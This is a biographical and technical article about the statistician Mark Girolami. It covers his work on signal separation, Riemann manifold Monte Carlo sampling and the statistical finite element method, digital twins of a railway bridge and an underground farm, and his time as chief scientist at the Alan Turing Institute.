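# Mark Girolami: career, research and role at the Alan Turing Institute

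## From IBM engineer to professor of statistics, 1985 to 2018

Mark Girolami is a British statistician who has been the Sir Kirby Laing Professor of Civil Engineering at the University of Cambridge since 2019. In October 2021 he became the first chief scientist of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for research in AI and data science, and in 2026 he was its acting chief executive.

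Girolami was born in 1963 in Irvine, North Ayrshire, and took a BSc at the University of Glasgow. He started out as a mechanical engineer, he told Tomkins in *The data-centric engineering revolution*, an interview for an engineering journal. He worked for IBM from 1985 to 1994, as a chartered engineer according to the University of Cambridge's *Mark Girolami* profile. He then left for a doctorate in statistical signal processing at the University of Paisley, which he did part-time while working at the university. He told the New Statesman that this was the most challenging moment of his career, and that giving up a comfortable salary to start again as a student had been a risk. Colin Fyfe supervised the thesis, *Self-organising neural networks for signal separation*, which Girolami completed in 1997.

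### Separating mixed signals

The thesis belongs to a field known as independent component analysis (ICA). Suppose two people speak at once in a room with two microphones. Each microphone picks up both voices, in proportions that depend on where it stands:

x₁ = a₁₁s₁ + a₁₂s₂
x₂ = a₂₁s₁ + a₂₂s₂

Here s₁ and s₂ are the voices and x₁ and x₂ the recordings. Anyone who knew the four weights could solve for the voices with school algebra. But the listener has only the recordings, and infinitely many combinations of weights and voices would produce them.

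ICA solves this by assuming that the two voices are statistically independent, so the value of one at a given instant gives no information about the other. The recordings are not independent, since each contains both speakers. ICA therefore looks for a matrix W that turns the recordings x into outputs u = Wx that are as independent as possible. These outputs are the original voices, except that their order and loudness remain unknown. The method fails if both sources follow the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, because two independent Gaussian signals of equal strength have the same joint distribution after any rotation.

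Infomax, an algorithm that Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski published in 1995, finds W by passing the outputs through a fixed S-shaped curve and adjusting W until the result carries as much information as possible. The choice of curve amounts to a guess about the sources. The usual curve suits sharply peaked distributions such as speech, which stays close to silence most of the time and now and then takes a large value. It does badly with flat distributions, such as that of a steady hum. Te-Won Lee, Girolami and Sejnowski removed this restriction in 1999 with the extended infomax algorithm, which changes W at each step in proportion to

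[I − K tanh(u)uᵀ − uuᵀ] W

K is a diagonal matrix with an entry of +1 for each output that looks peaked and −1 for each that looks flat. The algorithm estimates these signs from the outputs as it runs, so it can separate a mixture of both kinds of source without the user knowing beforehand which is which. Girolami also published a book on ICA in 1999 and edited another in 2000.

### Glasgow and the problem of sampling

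After his doctorate, Girolami returned to Glasgow. The Cambridge profile leaves out his years there, but by April 2010 he was affiliated with both computing science and statistics at Glasgow. From 2007 to 2012 he also held an Advanced Research Fellowship from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funding body. Much of his work in this period concerned biology. In 2008 he and Vyshemirsky published a method for ranking rival models of biochemical systems, and he also co-edited two volumes on computational and statistical systems biology. Models of biochemical systems are often sets of differential equations with unknown constants, and the statistician has to estimate those constants from measurements and work out how certain the estimates are.

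Bayes' rule gives the answer in principle. If θ stands for the unknown quantities and y for the data, then

p(θ | y) = p(y | θ) p(θ) / p(y)

The prior p(θ) expresses what one believed before seeing the data, and the likelihood p(y | θ) is the probability of the data for a given θ. The left-hand side is the posterior distribution, which expresses what one should believe afterwards. The denominator is an integral over every possible θ, and for many models nobody can compute it.

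Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) methods avoid the integral by wandering. From the current point θ the algorithm proposes a new point θ*, drawn from some distribution q, and moves there with probability

min{1, p(θ* | y) q(θ | θ*) / [p(θ | y) q(θ* | θ)]}

Only a ratio of posterior probabilities appears, so p(y) cancels. In the long run the chain visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability, so the visited points can be used to approximate the distribution. How long this takes depends on the proposals. Small random steps are usually accepted but barely move the chain, while large ones mostly land in improbable places and are rejected. Either way, successive points resemble each other, and 5,000 of them may carry only as much information as 50 independent draws. Statisticians call the equivalent number of independent draws, here 50, the effective sample size.

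Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which Duane and three fellow physicists introduced in 1987, takes longer steps. It treats θ as the position of a particle on a landscape whose height is −log p(θ | y), so that probable regions are valleys. Each round gives the particle a random momentum r, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with covariance M (the "mass matrix"), and simulates its motion under Newton's laws for a while. The end point becomes the proposal. The drawback is that the user has to choose M.

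A small example shows how much the choice matters. If a posterior has two independent Gaussian unknowns with standard deviations 1 and 100, and M is the identity matrix, the particle oscillates in both directions, with a period of 2π (about 6.3) in the narrow direction and 200π (about 628) in the wide one. A computer follows the motion in steps of length ε, and the narrow direction makes the calculation diverge once ε exceeds 2. The wide coordinate needs a quarter of its period, about 157 units of time, to become independent of its starting value. With ε = 0.5, that takes 314 steps, each requiring a new calculation of the slope. After six steps, the particle has typically moved only 3 units in the wide direction, where the standard deviation is 100.

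### The 2011 paper

In his best-known work, Girolami tried to remove the need for users to choose M. *Riemann Manifold Langevin and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (Girolami, Calderhead and Chin, 2010) first circulated as a draft in April 2010, when Girolami and Ben Calderhead were at Glasgow and Siu Chin, a physicist, was at Texas A&M University. The later version, *Riemann manifold Langevin and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo methods* (Girolami and Calderhead, 2011), lists Girolami and Calderhead at University College London (UCL), so Girolami moved there between the spring of 2010 and early 2011. Calderhead held a doctoral scholarship from Microsoft Research at the time, and Chin is among the discussants.

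Their proposal is to replace the fixed M with a matrix G(θ) that changes with the particle's position. The total energy, or Hamiltonian, becomes

H(θ, r) = −L(θ) + ½ log{(2π)ᴰ |G(θ)|} + ½ rᵀ G(θ)⁻¹ r

where L is the logarithm of the posterior density and D the number of unknowns. The first term is the height of the landscape and the last is the energy of motion. The middle term is there for bookkeeping: it ensures that if one ignores the momentum and looks only at the positions, they follow exactly the posterior one wanted.

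For G the two authors use the Fisher information,

−E[∂² log p(y | θ) / ∂θ²]

to which they add the corresponding second derivative of the prior, also with a minus sign. The Fisher information is large in directions where a small change in θ would visibly alter the data one expects, and small where it would hardly matter. C. R. Rao showed in 1945 that it defines a distance between probability distributions. The space of parameters then becomes a curved surface, a Riemann manifold, with G as its local ruler.

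Suppose the two unknowns in the example above are means with a flat prior, each measured once, with errors of size 1 and 100. Then G is diagonal with entries 1 and 1/10,000. The momentum in the wide direction now has a standard deviation of 0.01, but velocity is G⁻¹r, so the typical speed is 10,000 × 0.01 = 100. Both coordinates swing with a period of 2π. A quarter of a period is 1.57, so about three steps of length 0.5 do what previously took 314 steps.

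G is the same everywhere in this example, and a user who knew the two standard deviations could have set M = G by hand. A varying metric is useful when the posterior's width changes from place to place. Girolami and Calderhead illustrate this with N observations from a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and standard deviation σ, where G has diagonal entries N/σ² and 2N/σ². As σ grows, the same step in μ is a shorter distance as measured by G, so a sampler that uses G takes longer steps where σ is larger.

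The varying metric complicates the simulation. The usual step-by-step scheme, the leapfrog, loses two properties once G depends on θ: it can no longer run backwards along the same path, and it no longer preserves volume. The acceptance rule needs both. Girolami and Calderhead therefore take over a generalised leapfrog from numerical mechanics. With r′ for the momentum after half a step, and θ⁺ and r⁺ for position and momentum after a whole one, it consists of

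r′ = r − (ε/2) ∇θH(θ, r′)
θ⁺ = θ + (ε/2) [∇ᵣH(θ, r′) + ∇ᵣH(θ⁺, r′)]
r⁺ = r′ − (ε/2) ∇θH(θ⁺, r′)

The unknown r′ appears on both sides of the opening line, and θ⁺ on both sides of the next. The program solves each by feeding its current guess back into the right-hand side until the numbers settle, which typically took five or six rounds. After a chosen number of steps the particle arrives at (θ*, r*), and the chain moves there with probability

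min{1, exp[H(θ, r) − H(θ*, r*)]}

Exact motion would conserve energy and every proposal would succeed. The rule corrects for the error that finite steps introduce.

The paper also presents a related method, MMALA, that takes less computation. It is a manifold version of the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), which takes a single noisy step uphill and then applies an accept-or-reject test. MMALA uses G to measure that step, and a simplified form ignores how G changes from point to point.

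### What the tests found

Girolami and Calderhead tried the methods on four kinds of problem: logistic regression on five standard data sets, a model of fluctuating volatility with 2,000 simulated observations, a spatial point process on a 64 × 64 grid, and a pair of differential equations with three unknown constants. They measured the computing time per effectively independent draw of the worst-sampled unknown. In the table, RMHMC is their Riemann manifold version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC).

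| Problem (seconds per effective draw) | MALA | HMC | MMALA | RMHMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian credit, 15 coefficients | 0.122 | 0.027 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| German credit, 25 coefficients | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.070 | 0.052 |
| Volatility model, 2,000 hidden values | 4.53 | 1.04 | 34.2 | 0.34 |
| Spatial process, 4,096 hidden values | 7,836 | – | 24.1 | 1.5 |
| Differential equations, 3 constants | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.037 | 0.083 |

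The most striking figure comes from the spatial process, where MALA needed more than two hours for each effective draw, even after a change of variables and careful tuning, while RMHMC needed a second and a half. But G is constant in that problem once the parameters that govern the spatial field are fixed, as it is for the hidden values in the volatility model. In both cases, as the paper notes, RMHMC amounts to ordinary Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with a very well chosen mass matrix. The largest gains in the paper are therefore evidence for using the Fisher information to set the scale, but much weaker evidence for letting the scale vary as the particle moves.

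Where G does vary, the results are mixed. On the German credit data, RMHMC produced nearly independent draws, at least 4,757 effective ones out of 5,000 compared with 3,182 for plain HMC, but it was slower per effective draw because each step took much longer. Simplified MMALA was the fastest method in the table for that dataset, at 0.012 seconds per effective draw. Girolami and Calderhead concluded that their methods had proved superior to similar ones "in all cases", but these figures do not support so broad a claim.

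### The reading and the objections

The Royal Statistical Society has a tradition of "read papers", which their authors present at a meeting and the society's journal prints together with the comments. Girolami and Calderhead read theirs on 13 October 2010. The debate had started a month earlier, when Christian Robert's research group in Paris studied the paper together and Robert posted comments online. *Riemann, Langevin & Hamilton [reply]* (Xi'an, 2010) carried Girolami's prompt response. Several of the group's comments appeared again in *Discussions on the Read Paper by Girolami and Calderhead*, a collection by Barthelmé, Beffy and colleagues (2010).

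Girolami told the New Statesman that the reading drew the largest number of contributed discussions in the society's history. The University of Cambridge's *Professor Mark Girolami receives honour from the Royal Statistical Society*, a 2023 announcement adapted from the society's own release, repeats the claim, which gives it better support than his memory alone. In print, the paper takes up the first 36 pages of a 92-page item, and the discussion follows. Rao sent a contribution from Hyderabad, 65 years after the article that introduced the metric.

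Most of the contributors were admiring, but many worried about how much computation the methods need. Bhadra (2011), in *Discussion of "Riemann manifold Langevin and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo methods"*, pointed out that the full methods need derivatives of the log-likelihood up to the third order, as well as the inverse of G. The work of inverting a matrix grows with the cube of its size, so doubling the number of unknowns multiplies it by eight. Daniel Roy of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology saw this as a formidable barrier for models with thousands or millions of parameters. The paper said that the cubic scaling deserved further consideration, which David Draper of the University of California, Santa Cruz, called an understatement.

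Girolami and Calderhead gave a partial answer in the paper. In some models, such as the volatility model, G consists mostly of zeros and is quick to invert, and RMHMC ran faster than plain HMC on that model. Rival methods that learn a covariance matrix as they run have the same cubic scaling. For logistic regression with more than about 100 covariates, they accepted that a varying metric would be infeasible and suggested using a constant one from linear regression.

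G could also be hard to obtain. For many models, including mixtures of distributions, no formula for the Fisher information exists. The obvious substitute is the curvature of the log-likelihood at the observed data, but this need not be positive definite, so it can assign negative squared lengths and cannot define distances. Guerrera, Rue and Simpson, in Trondheim, reported that in their experience this often happened far from the bulk of the probability. Girolami and Calderhead suggested estimating the matrix from the spread of the likelihood's gradient across the data points, though they left open what geometry would result. John Skilling objected to the Fisher metric itself, arguing that small-scale roughness in a model could attract the sampler for no good statistical reason.

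Robert doubted whether the physics was worth simulating so faithfully. The accept-or-reject step corrects any error in the simulation, so a cruder scheme needing less computation might do as well. Barthelmé and Chopin explained the gains more simply, saying that the new methods use a better local approximation to the posterior, much as Newton's method does in optimisation, and that the simplified version captures most of the benefit. The logistic regression results support their explanation.

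Some contributors had tested the methods and reported failures. Stathopoulos and Filippone, both at Glasgow, tried a model with a strongly skewed posterior. They obtained a minimum effective sample size of 26 from 3,000 draws with RMHMC, against 244 with an adaptive version of the old random-step algorithm, because the skewness had forced the simulation into tiny steps. Dirk Husmeier applied RMHMC to a posterior with two separate peaks and found that it stayed on one of them, since the chance of enough momentum to cross the gap was below 10⁻²⁰. Adding occasional long random jumps fixed the problem. For the differential equations, Mira and Haario used a random-step method with a sensible covariance matrix and got better efficiency than any reported in the paper. They remarked that "vanilla algorithms are difficult to beat in relatively easy examples".

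Bornn and Cornebise, by contrast, showed RMHMC following a long curved ridge from end to end while ordinary HMC bounced back and forth across it. A group at Warwick proved a more general advantage, that on a family of one-dimensional distributions a form of MMALA converges at a geometric rate even when the tails are so heavy that neither the random-step method nor MALA does. Together, these contributions suggest that the method is worth the extra computation on strongly curved or unevenly scaled posteriors of moderate size, and that a simpler method is usually enough elsewhere.

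Later practice seems to have been much the same. Stan, a widely used package for Bayesian statistics first released in 2012, runs Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with a mass matrix that it estimates during a warm-up phase and then holds fixed. This avoids the repeated inversions but applies a single scale to the whole posterior. The University of Cambridge's 2023 announcement lists whole-heart models, turbulent combustion, deep learning, virus transmission and the monitoring of structures as applications of "these Monte Carlo methods" in general, without specifying how many use a varying metric. Work on the theory continued with *Information-Geometric Markov Chain Monte Carlo Methods Using Diffusions*, which reviewed the choice of metric for different problems, and a 2017 account of the geometric foundations of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which Girolami published with Betancourt, Byrne and Livingstone.

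### Warwick, Imperial and the honours of these years

Girolami moved from UCL to the University of Warwick, though the title and dates of his post there are hard to establish. *Network on Computational Statistics and Machine Learning*, a record kept by UKRI, the UK's main public research funder, lists Warwick as lead organisation and Girolami as principal investigator. The partners included DeepMind, Microsoft Research and his old employer IBM, and papers from the network date from 2016 and 2017. An author biography, The Portobello Bookshop's *Mark Girolami*, mentions only an honorary professorship in computer science at Warwick, and the career summary in the interview by Tomkins omits Warwick. Slides from a seminar Girolami gave there present the samplers of 2011 alongside a problem in heat conduction, an early sign of his turn towards engineering.

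His last post before Cambridge was the Chair of Statistics in the Department of Mathematics at Imperial College London. His University of Cambridge profile lists the title but no starting date. During these years he was also a founding executive director of the Alan Turing Institute, which opened in 2015.

In 2012 Girolami received a Royal Society Wolfson Research Merit Award and moved from his first EPSRC fellowship to an Established Career Fellowship. The second fellowship ran until 2018 according to his Cambridge profile, but until 2017 according to the bookshop's biography. He is also a fellow of the Royal Society of Edinburgh, though the Cambridge profile does not date his election. In 2017 he gave the Institute of Mathematical Statistics' Medallion Lecture at the Joint Statistical Meeting and the Bernoulli Society's Forum Lecture at the European Meeting of Statisticians.

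## Data-centric engineering and the Cambridge chair, 2015 to 2021

The British government set up the Alan Turing Institute in 2015. Its aim, Girolami told Xandra (2023) in *Thinking Machines and Data-Centric Engineering, with The Alan Turing Institute's Mark Girolami*, was to make "big leaps in what was then called data science" and so improve the world. After serving as a founding executive director, he led its data-centric engineering programme, starting in 2016 according to the University of Cambridge's *Professor Mark Girolami selected as Chief Scientist of The Alan Turing Institute*. The Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity concerned with engineering safety, funded the programme. *The Future Role Of AI And The UK National AI Strategy*, a reposted interview from 2021, puts the foundation's investment at £10 million, though the amount is less certain.

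Girolami uses "data-centric engineering" to mean engineering that puts measured data at the centre of design, operation and maintenance. Victorian engineers already designed with empirical laws drawn from experiments and measurements, and in his view only the volume and detail of the data are new. He told Tomkins that aerospace had worked this way since the early 1960s, when Rolls-Royce began to sell engine power by the hour, and that civil engineering stood to change more because it was further behind.

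That definition is broad enough to cover most of engineering. *Introducing data-centric engineering to instrumented infrastructure* uses a narrower one, the study of engineered systems by combining data-driven models with physics-based ones. This is difficult because an engineer's computer model of a bridge and the stream of readings from that bridge give different answers, and the engineer needs a rule for combining them. The same difficulty arises with a digital twin, a computer model of one particular object that is kept up to date with measurements from that object.

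### A statistician in the civil engineering chair

In March 2019 Cambridge elected Girolami to the Sir Kirby Laing Professorship of Civil Engineering. His predecessor, Robert Mair, had held the chair from 2011 to 2017 and founded the Centre for Smart Infrastructure and Construction (CSIC), according to the Institution of Civil Engineers' biography *Professor Lord Robert Mair*. "I'm not a civil engineer," Girolami told Xandra, and said his Cambridge colleagues usually introduce him with that joke.

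A statistician was a reasonable choice because Mair's centre had spent years fixing sensors to viaducts, bridges and tunnels, and the readings needed interpreting. Girolami describes himself as a statistician who studies how measuring physical things can improve their design and operation. He also had engineering experience from IBM, where he had worked on automated manufacturing and on fluid dynamics in the design of electronics, according to the Institute of Mathematical Statistics' *Mark Girolami to lead Cambridge's Centre for Digital Built Britain* (2019).

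That headline refers to the new professor's additional role as academic lead of a Cambridge centre for digital methods in the built environment. The centre closed in September 2022 at the end of a five-year mission. Girolami also brought with him the Research Chair in Data Centric Engineering that he already held at Imperial, which was jointly sponsored by the Lloyd's Register Foundation and the Royal Academy of Engineering, according to the Centre for Digital Built Britain's *Prof Mark Girolami announced as the Sir Kirby Laing Professors*. The foundation was thus backing both his programme at the Turing and his own research post.

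At Cambridge he became an academic director of CSIC and, according to his university profile, a fellow of Christ's College. *Professor Mark Girolami*, a profile from C2D3, the university's centre for data-driven research, listed him as editor-in-chief of two journals, *Statistics and Computing* and the new open-access *Data-Centric Engineering*. It also announced that he would give the 2020 Turing Talk, a lecture run by two professional bodies for computing and engineering, in London, Manchester and Belfast.

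### The statistical finite element method

Girolami's main technical contribution to the field is a rule for combining a model with measurements. Girolami, Febrianto and colleagues (2019), in *The statistical finite element method (statFEM) for coherent synthesis of observation data*, start from the finite element method, the standard way of computing how a structure behaves. It divides the structure into small pieces and turns the physical equations into a system

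Au = f

where f holds the loads, A the stiffness of the structure and u the unknown displacements at the corners of the pieces. Solving it gives one answer, with no indication of how far to trust it. Engineers have traditionally covered the doubt with safety factors.

StatFEM begins by admitting that nobody knows the loads exactly. If f has a Gaussian distribution with mean f̄ and covariance C_f, then u is Gaussian too, with

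ū = A⁻¹f̄ and C_u = A⁻¹C_fA⁻ᵀ

This distribution serves as the prior. Because the uncertainty is propagated through the physical model, displacements at different points are correlated in ways that depend on the structure, so a reading at one point gives information about others. If the material properties are also uncertain, A is random too, and the solution is no longer exactly Gaussian. The method then approximates it with a first-order expansion.

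The next ingredient is a model of the data, which Girolami and his co-authors adapt from work by Kennedy and O'Hagan in 2001:

y = ρPu + d + e

Here y holds the sensor readings, and P picks out from u the quantities that the sensors measure. The number ρ rescales the model's prediction, d is the model error and e is sensor noise. The true response of the structure is ρPu + d, which the sensors would report if they were perfect. The model error has mean zero, and its covariance between two points x and x′ is

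σ_d² exp(−|x − x′|² / 2ℓ_d²)

so σ_d sets its typical size and ℓ_d the distance over which it stays similar.

Bayes' rule then gives a posterior for u that is again Gaussian. With C_d and C_e for the covariances of model error and noise, its mean and covariance are

ū + K(y/ρ − Pū) and C_u − KPC_u

where K = C_uPᵀ[(C_d + C_e)/ρ² + PC_uPᵀ]⁻¹

K determines how much of the difference between the sensor readings and the model's predictions goes into the new estimate. The matrix inside the brackets has one row per sensor, so it stays small even when the finite element model is large.

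Suppose a model predicts that a beam will sag by 10 mm, with a standard deviation of 2 mm, and a sensor with a standard deviation of 1 mm reads 13 mm. If ρ is 1 and there is no model error, K is 4/(1 + 4) = 0.8. The posterior mean is 10 + 0.8 × 3 = 12.4 mm, which is closer to the sensor reading because the sensor is more precise. The posterior variance is 4 − 0.8 × 4 = 0.8 mm², a standard deviation of about 0.9 mm. If the model error d also has a standard deviation of 2 mm, K drops to 4/9 and the estimate of u moves only to 11.3 mm, with a standard deviation of 1.5 mm, because part of the discrepancy may be due to d.

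In practice the user does not know ρ, σ_d and ℓ_d, so StatFEM estimates them from the readings with a standard MCMC algorithm. The elaborate samplers of 2011 are hardly needed for three unknowns. StatFEM then inserts the parameters' averages into the formulas as if they were exact. It applies Bayes' rule again to rank competing finite element models by how probable they make the data.

The paper tested the method on synthetic data, where the right answer is known. In one dimension, the true response had a small ripple that the finite element model lacked. With readings at 4, 11 or 33 points, repeated up to 1,000 times, the posterior mean moved towards the true curve. At 11 points, the standard deviation of ρ fell from 0.116 after one reading to 0.003 after 1,000. In another test, four meshes of different fineness each generated a data set, and the method correctly identified the mesh behind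 each one. For a two-dimensional plate with a hole, the model used 208 triangles, while the "truth" was computed with 53,248. The match was good on average, but the stated uncertainty was slightly too small near the centre of the plate and too large near its edge, because the assumed form of the model error did not fit.

Girolami and colleagues list other limits. The expansion for uncertain materials works only when the variations are small. Readings alone cannot cleanly separate model error from sensor noise, so the user needs informative priors. They also concede that a purely statistical model may work just as well for a simple system with plentiful data.

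Later work has mostly widened the method's use. *Stochastic PDE representation of random fields for large-scale Gaussian process regression* (2023) addressed models with several hundred thousand unknowns. *Probabilistic Super-Resolution for High-Fidelity Physical System Simulations with Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) took its prior for sharpening coarse simulations from statFEM, and *Unsupervised Constitutive Model Discovery from Sparse and Noisy Data* (2025) used statFEM to reconstruct displacements in a search for the laws that govern a material. *Statistical finite elements for sequential data synthesis in solid dynamics* (Kavrakov, Jetti and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Girolami's department, extended the method to structures in motion, updating the estimate at each time step as new data arrive. Its tests also used synthetic data.

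*The Bayesian Finite Element Method in Inverse Problems* (2025) was more critical. It compared ways of handling the error that comes from dividing a structure into pieces. StatFEM learns this error from data, and its results converged only when there were enough observations. The comparison favoured modelling the error at its source where possible. It tested only one form of statFEM's error term, so the results point to a risk with sparse data more than a general weakness in the method.

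### The railway bridge in Staffordshire

Febrianto, Butler and colleagues, including Girolami, applied the method to a steel railway bridge on the West Coast Main Line in *Digital twinning of self-sensing structures using the statistical finite element method* (2021). The bridge is 27 metres long and was completed in 2016. Optical fibres along its beams carry 108 strain sensors. Each sensor is a grating in the glass that reflects one wavelength of laser light, and that wavelength shifts when the steel stretches or shortens.

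The test case was a four-carriage passenger train crossing at about 131 km/h. The team used readings from 40 sensors on the east main beam, each read 501 times in two seconds, to estimate a typical model error of 4.1 microstrain (millionths of the original length), about four times the sensor noise of 1 microstrain. Combining the model with the measurements brought the estimates close to the measured strains, and the 95% bands for the true strain contained every measurement. This is a mild test, since the team had used the same measurements to set the width of the bands.

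A harder task was to predict strain in the west beam using only the east beam's sensors. The predictions mostly fell between those of the original model and the measured values, so the data helped, but the uncertainty hardly shrank. The team also found that 10 sensors gave nearly the same strain curves as 40, which could make future monitoring cheaper.

The uncertainty estimates for the fitted parameters are less reliable. The estimate of ρ was 0.871 ± 0.004 with 40 sensors and 0.946 ± 0.005 with 10, a difference far larger than those margins. A likely cause is that the calculation treats the model's errors as independent between readings taken 4 milliseconds apart. Some of these errors are permanent, because the model joins every cross beam rigidly to the main beams, while every second joint on the real bridge is pinned.

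In interviews, Girolami has made claims that go beyond these results. He told Xandra that Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway infrastructure, had embedded about 180 sensors in the concrete. CSIC's *Monitoring and modelling of dynamic strain of railway bridges* describes two instrumented bridges, one concrete and one steel. CSIC's *Tomorrow's world* reports more than 400 sensors across the two, while Butler, Elshafie and Middleton report more than 500 in *Pervasive fibre optic sensor networks in bridges*. Girolami's figure may refer to one bridge.

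He also said that the bridge "is monitored continuously, it is controlled continuously", but strain sensors cannot control a bridge. The published data came from two years of sporadic monitoring that covered just over 130 trains. Continuous monitoring came later. The Centre for Digital Built Britain reports a permanent power supply and a real-time digital twin of one bridge, and CSIC (2022) called the project ongoing. The 2021 study did not test Girolami's claim that a twin can reveal a fault long before failure. Febrianto and colleagues proposed looking for damage by comparing the readings with models of predefined failures, which would be a separate experiment.

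### The farm under Clapham

Girolami's other favourite example is Growing Underground, a farm that raised herbs and salad under electric light, 33 metres below Clapham in south London. The site was a Second World War air-raid shelter, though he called it a disused tube line. *Digital twin of an urban-integrated hydroponic farm*, by Jans-Singh, Leeming and colleagues, describes the farm's digital twin. Girolami is the paper's last author, and it appeared in 2020 in the journal he edits. Ruchi Choudhary, of Cambridge and the Turing, led the research team.

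The twin used 89 variables from 25 sensors and the farmers' handwritten records. Lighting was the main influence on temperature, and therefore on growth. The researchers could not separate the effect of ventilation from that of the weather outside, and drifting sensors made the carbon dioxide readings unreliable. Their model forecast the temperature with a typical error below 1.3 °C. The farmers could use such forecasts to decide when to cut ventilation or bring in a heater.

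Girolami told Xandra that the twin had raised the farm's yield "by many percentage points". The University of Cambridge's *Growing Underground* puts the increase at 24% and reports that crops grew 7% faster on average. It credits farmers and researchers jointly and does not explain what these gains were measured against, so the twin's own share is unknown. The temperature forecast is better documented than the gains in yield and growth.

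The farm no longer exists. In March 2023 Girolami told listeners that they would probably find herbs from Clapham on their plates at Michelin-starred restaurants. Five weeks later, on 28 April, the company resolved to wind itself up, as The Gazette's *Resolutions for Winding-up* (2023) records. The farm used four times as much energy per unit of area as an ordinary greenhouse, and forecasting its temperature well was not enough to keep the company in business.

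### The Amsterdam footbridge and London's cameras

The Turing and CSIC also worked with the Dutch company MX3D on sensors for a 3D-printed steel footbridge over a canal in Amsterdam. Four robots welded the bridge from 4,500 kilograms of stainless steel, according to WorldAtlas' *World's First 3D-Printed Steel Bridge In Amsterdam*, and more than a hundred sensors sent data to a digital twin. Leroy Gardner and Craig Buchanan led the structural testing, according to Imperial College London's *World's first 3D-printed steel footbridge unveiled by Queen Máxima in Amsterdam*, so the safety case for the printed steel was not Girolami's work. The bridge opened on 15 July 2021. MX3D removed it in October 2023, when its two-year permit ran out, and planned to study it further at another site, Fabbaloo's *MX3D Bridge Removed After Two Year Permit Expires* (2023) reported.

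Girolami saw the bridge as a chance to study people as well as the steel structure. But he told Tomkins that pedestrians might not want to be filmed and that it was unclear who would own the data. He argued that engineers should settle such questions alongside the technical ones, before a system goes into use.

Researchers at the Turing had been using video feeds and sensors in a project on London's air quality, partly to count people in polluted places. During the Covid-19 pandemic, according to *The Future Role Of AI And The UK National AI Strategy*, they used the same feeds to check how well people kept to lockdown and distancing rules. Transport for London and Public Health England could then widen pavements or move bus stops where crowds formed. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Professor Mark Girolami FREng FRSE* lists the tools for Transport for London among the applications of his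 research.

Cameras used to study pollution were soon used to study whether people obeyed lockdown law, and passers-by had no obvious way to refuse. Counting people does not require their names, and wider pavements help pedestrians, but the cameras' purpose had changed. Girolami's rule of settling the ethics first is hard to apply here, because nobody planning an air-quality project would have asked the public about a lockdown.

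## First chief scientist of the Alan Turing Institute, 2021 to 2024

Until 2021 the Alan Turing Institute had no chief scientist. Girolami told the technology writer Bernard Marr in *The Future Role Of AI And The UK National AI Strategy* that the institute had been in "start-up" mode since 2015 and now needed someone to take charge of its overall scientific strategy. It recruited openly for the new post and chose Girolami, who started in October 2021. According to the University of Cambridge, he was to create and deliver the institute's scientific and innovation strategy and lead its approach to ethics and responsible innovation. Adrian Smith, the chief executive, also expected him to be "a key public face of the Institute".

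Girolami was appointed shortly after the government published its first National AI Strategy, a ten-year plan to make Britain a "global AI superpower". He said that the institute would provide a model of safe and ethical AI, and that it would link its research approach to equality, diversity and inclusion with its scientific strategy. Staff raised the subject of diversity with him in 2024.

The Royal Academy of Engineering elected Girolami a fellow in 2022. Its citation adds less familiar work to the bridges and the underground farm: faster design of Rolls-Royce engine components and a patented technique for validating banknotes in cash machines. In 2024 he received an honorary doctorate from the University of the West of Scotland, the successor to the University of Paisley, where he did his PhD.

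### The grand challenges

Girolami told Marr that he would spend his first 100 days looking for "global grand challenges" that data science and AI could help to solve. These would be the "north star" for everything the institute did over the next five to ten years. The institute published its choice in March 2023, about 17 months after he started, in a strategy called Turing 2.0. The three challenges were defence and national security, environment and sustainability, and the transformation of healthcare. According to Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute unveils strategy to support UK AI*, the institute had looked for fields that AI could transform and in which Britain was already well placed to lead.

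The Alan Turing Institute's *Turing 2.0* (2023) argues that Britain has pockets of excellent research, but few are large enough to solve a national problem alone, and that AI changes so fast that it is hard to bring the right people, ideas and data together. It therefore proposes that a national institute pick a few large problems and assemble teams around them. Girolami evidently liked this approach, since a later lecture of his, described in the University of Cambridge's *Engineering the Future and the Future of Engineering*, covered the same three subjects as *Turing 2.0*.

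The strategy appeared four months after ChatGPT's public release, but its introduction has only one short paragraph on large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and a remark about jobs. The plan was organised around fields of application, so it had no obvious place for a technology that is useful in all of them. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute hits ‘key milestone’ in AI strategy* later described Turing 2.0 as partly a response to the rise of large language models. But Girolami was already planning to build the institute's work around grand challenges in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release, so the basic design did not come from ChatGPT's success, even if the choice of challenges was still open.

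### The dispute over language models

Critics soon pointed to the omission. *A New National Purpose* (Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues, 2023) was a joint report for Tony Blair, the former prime minister, and William Hague, the former Conservative leader. It argued that the institute had "demonstrably not kept the UK at the cutting edge" of AI and that its functions should be wound down, Times Higher Education reported. Blair's think tank also complained that official advisers had missed the transformer, the design on which language models are built, and its use in those models until ChatGPT was headline news. It counted the institute's latest strategy among those that barely mentioned the subject, according to *How not to build an AI Institute* (2025). The same essay quotes Martin Goodson, then of the Royal Statistical Society, calling the institute "at best irrelevant to the development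 of modern AI in the UK".

The institute had paid some attention to language models. In February 2023 it held a symposium on them that drew about 350 people, "what seemed to be the entire UK machine learning research community", according to BCS IRSG's *Alan Turing Institute Conference on LLMs February 2023* (2023). In September the Alan Turing Institute (2023) sent written evidence on them to a House of Lords inquiry. The evidence combined the views of its researchers and was not a personal statement by Girolami. Both were discussions of models that others had built, which was close to Goodson's point.

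The institute does not seem to have answered Goodson or the Blair and Hague report directly. Jean Innes, its incoming chief executive, came closest to a defence when answering a question about a government taskforce. In the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), Innes said that most cutting-edge work was happening in industrial laboratories, and that their budgets for staff and computing called for a "step change" in approach.

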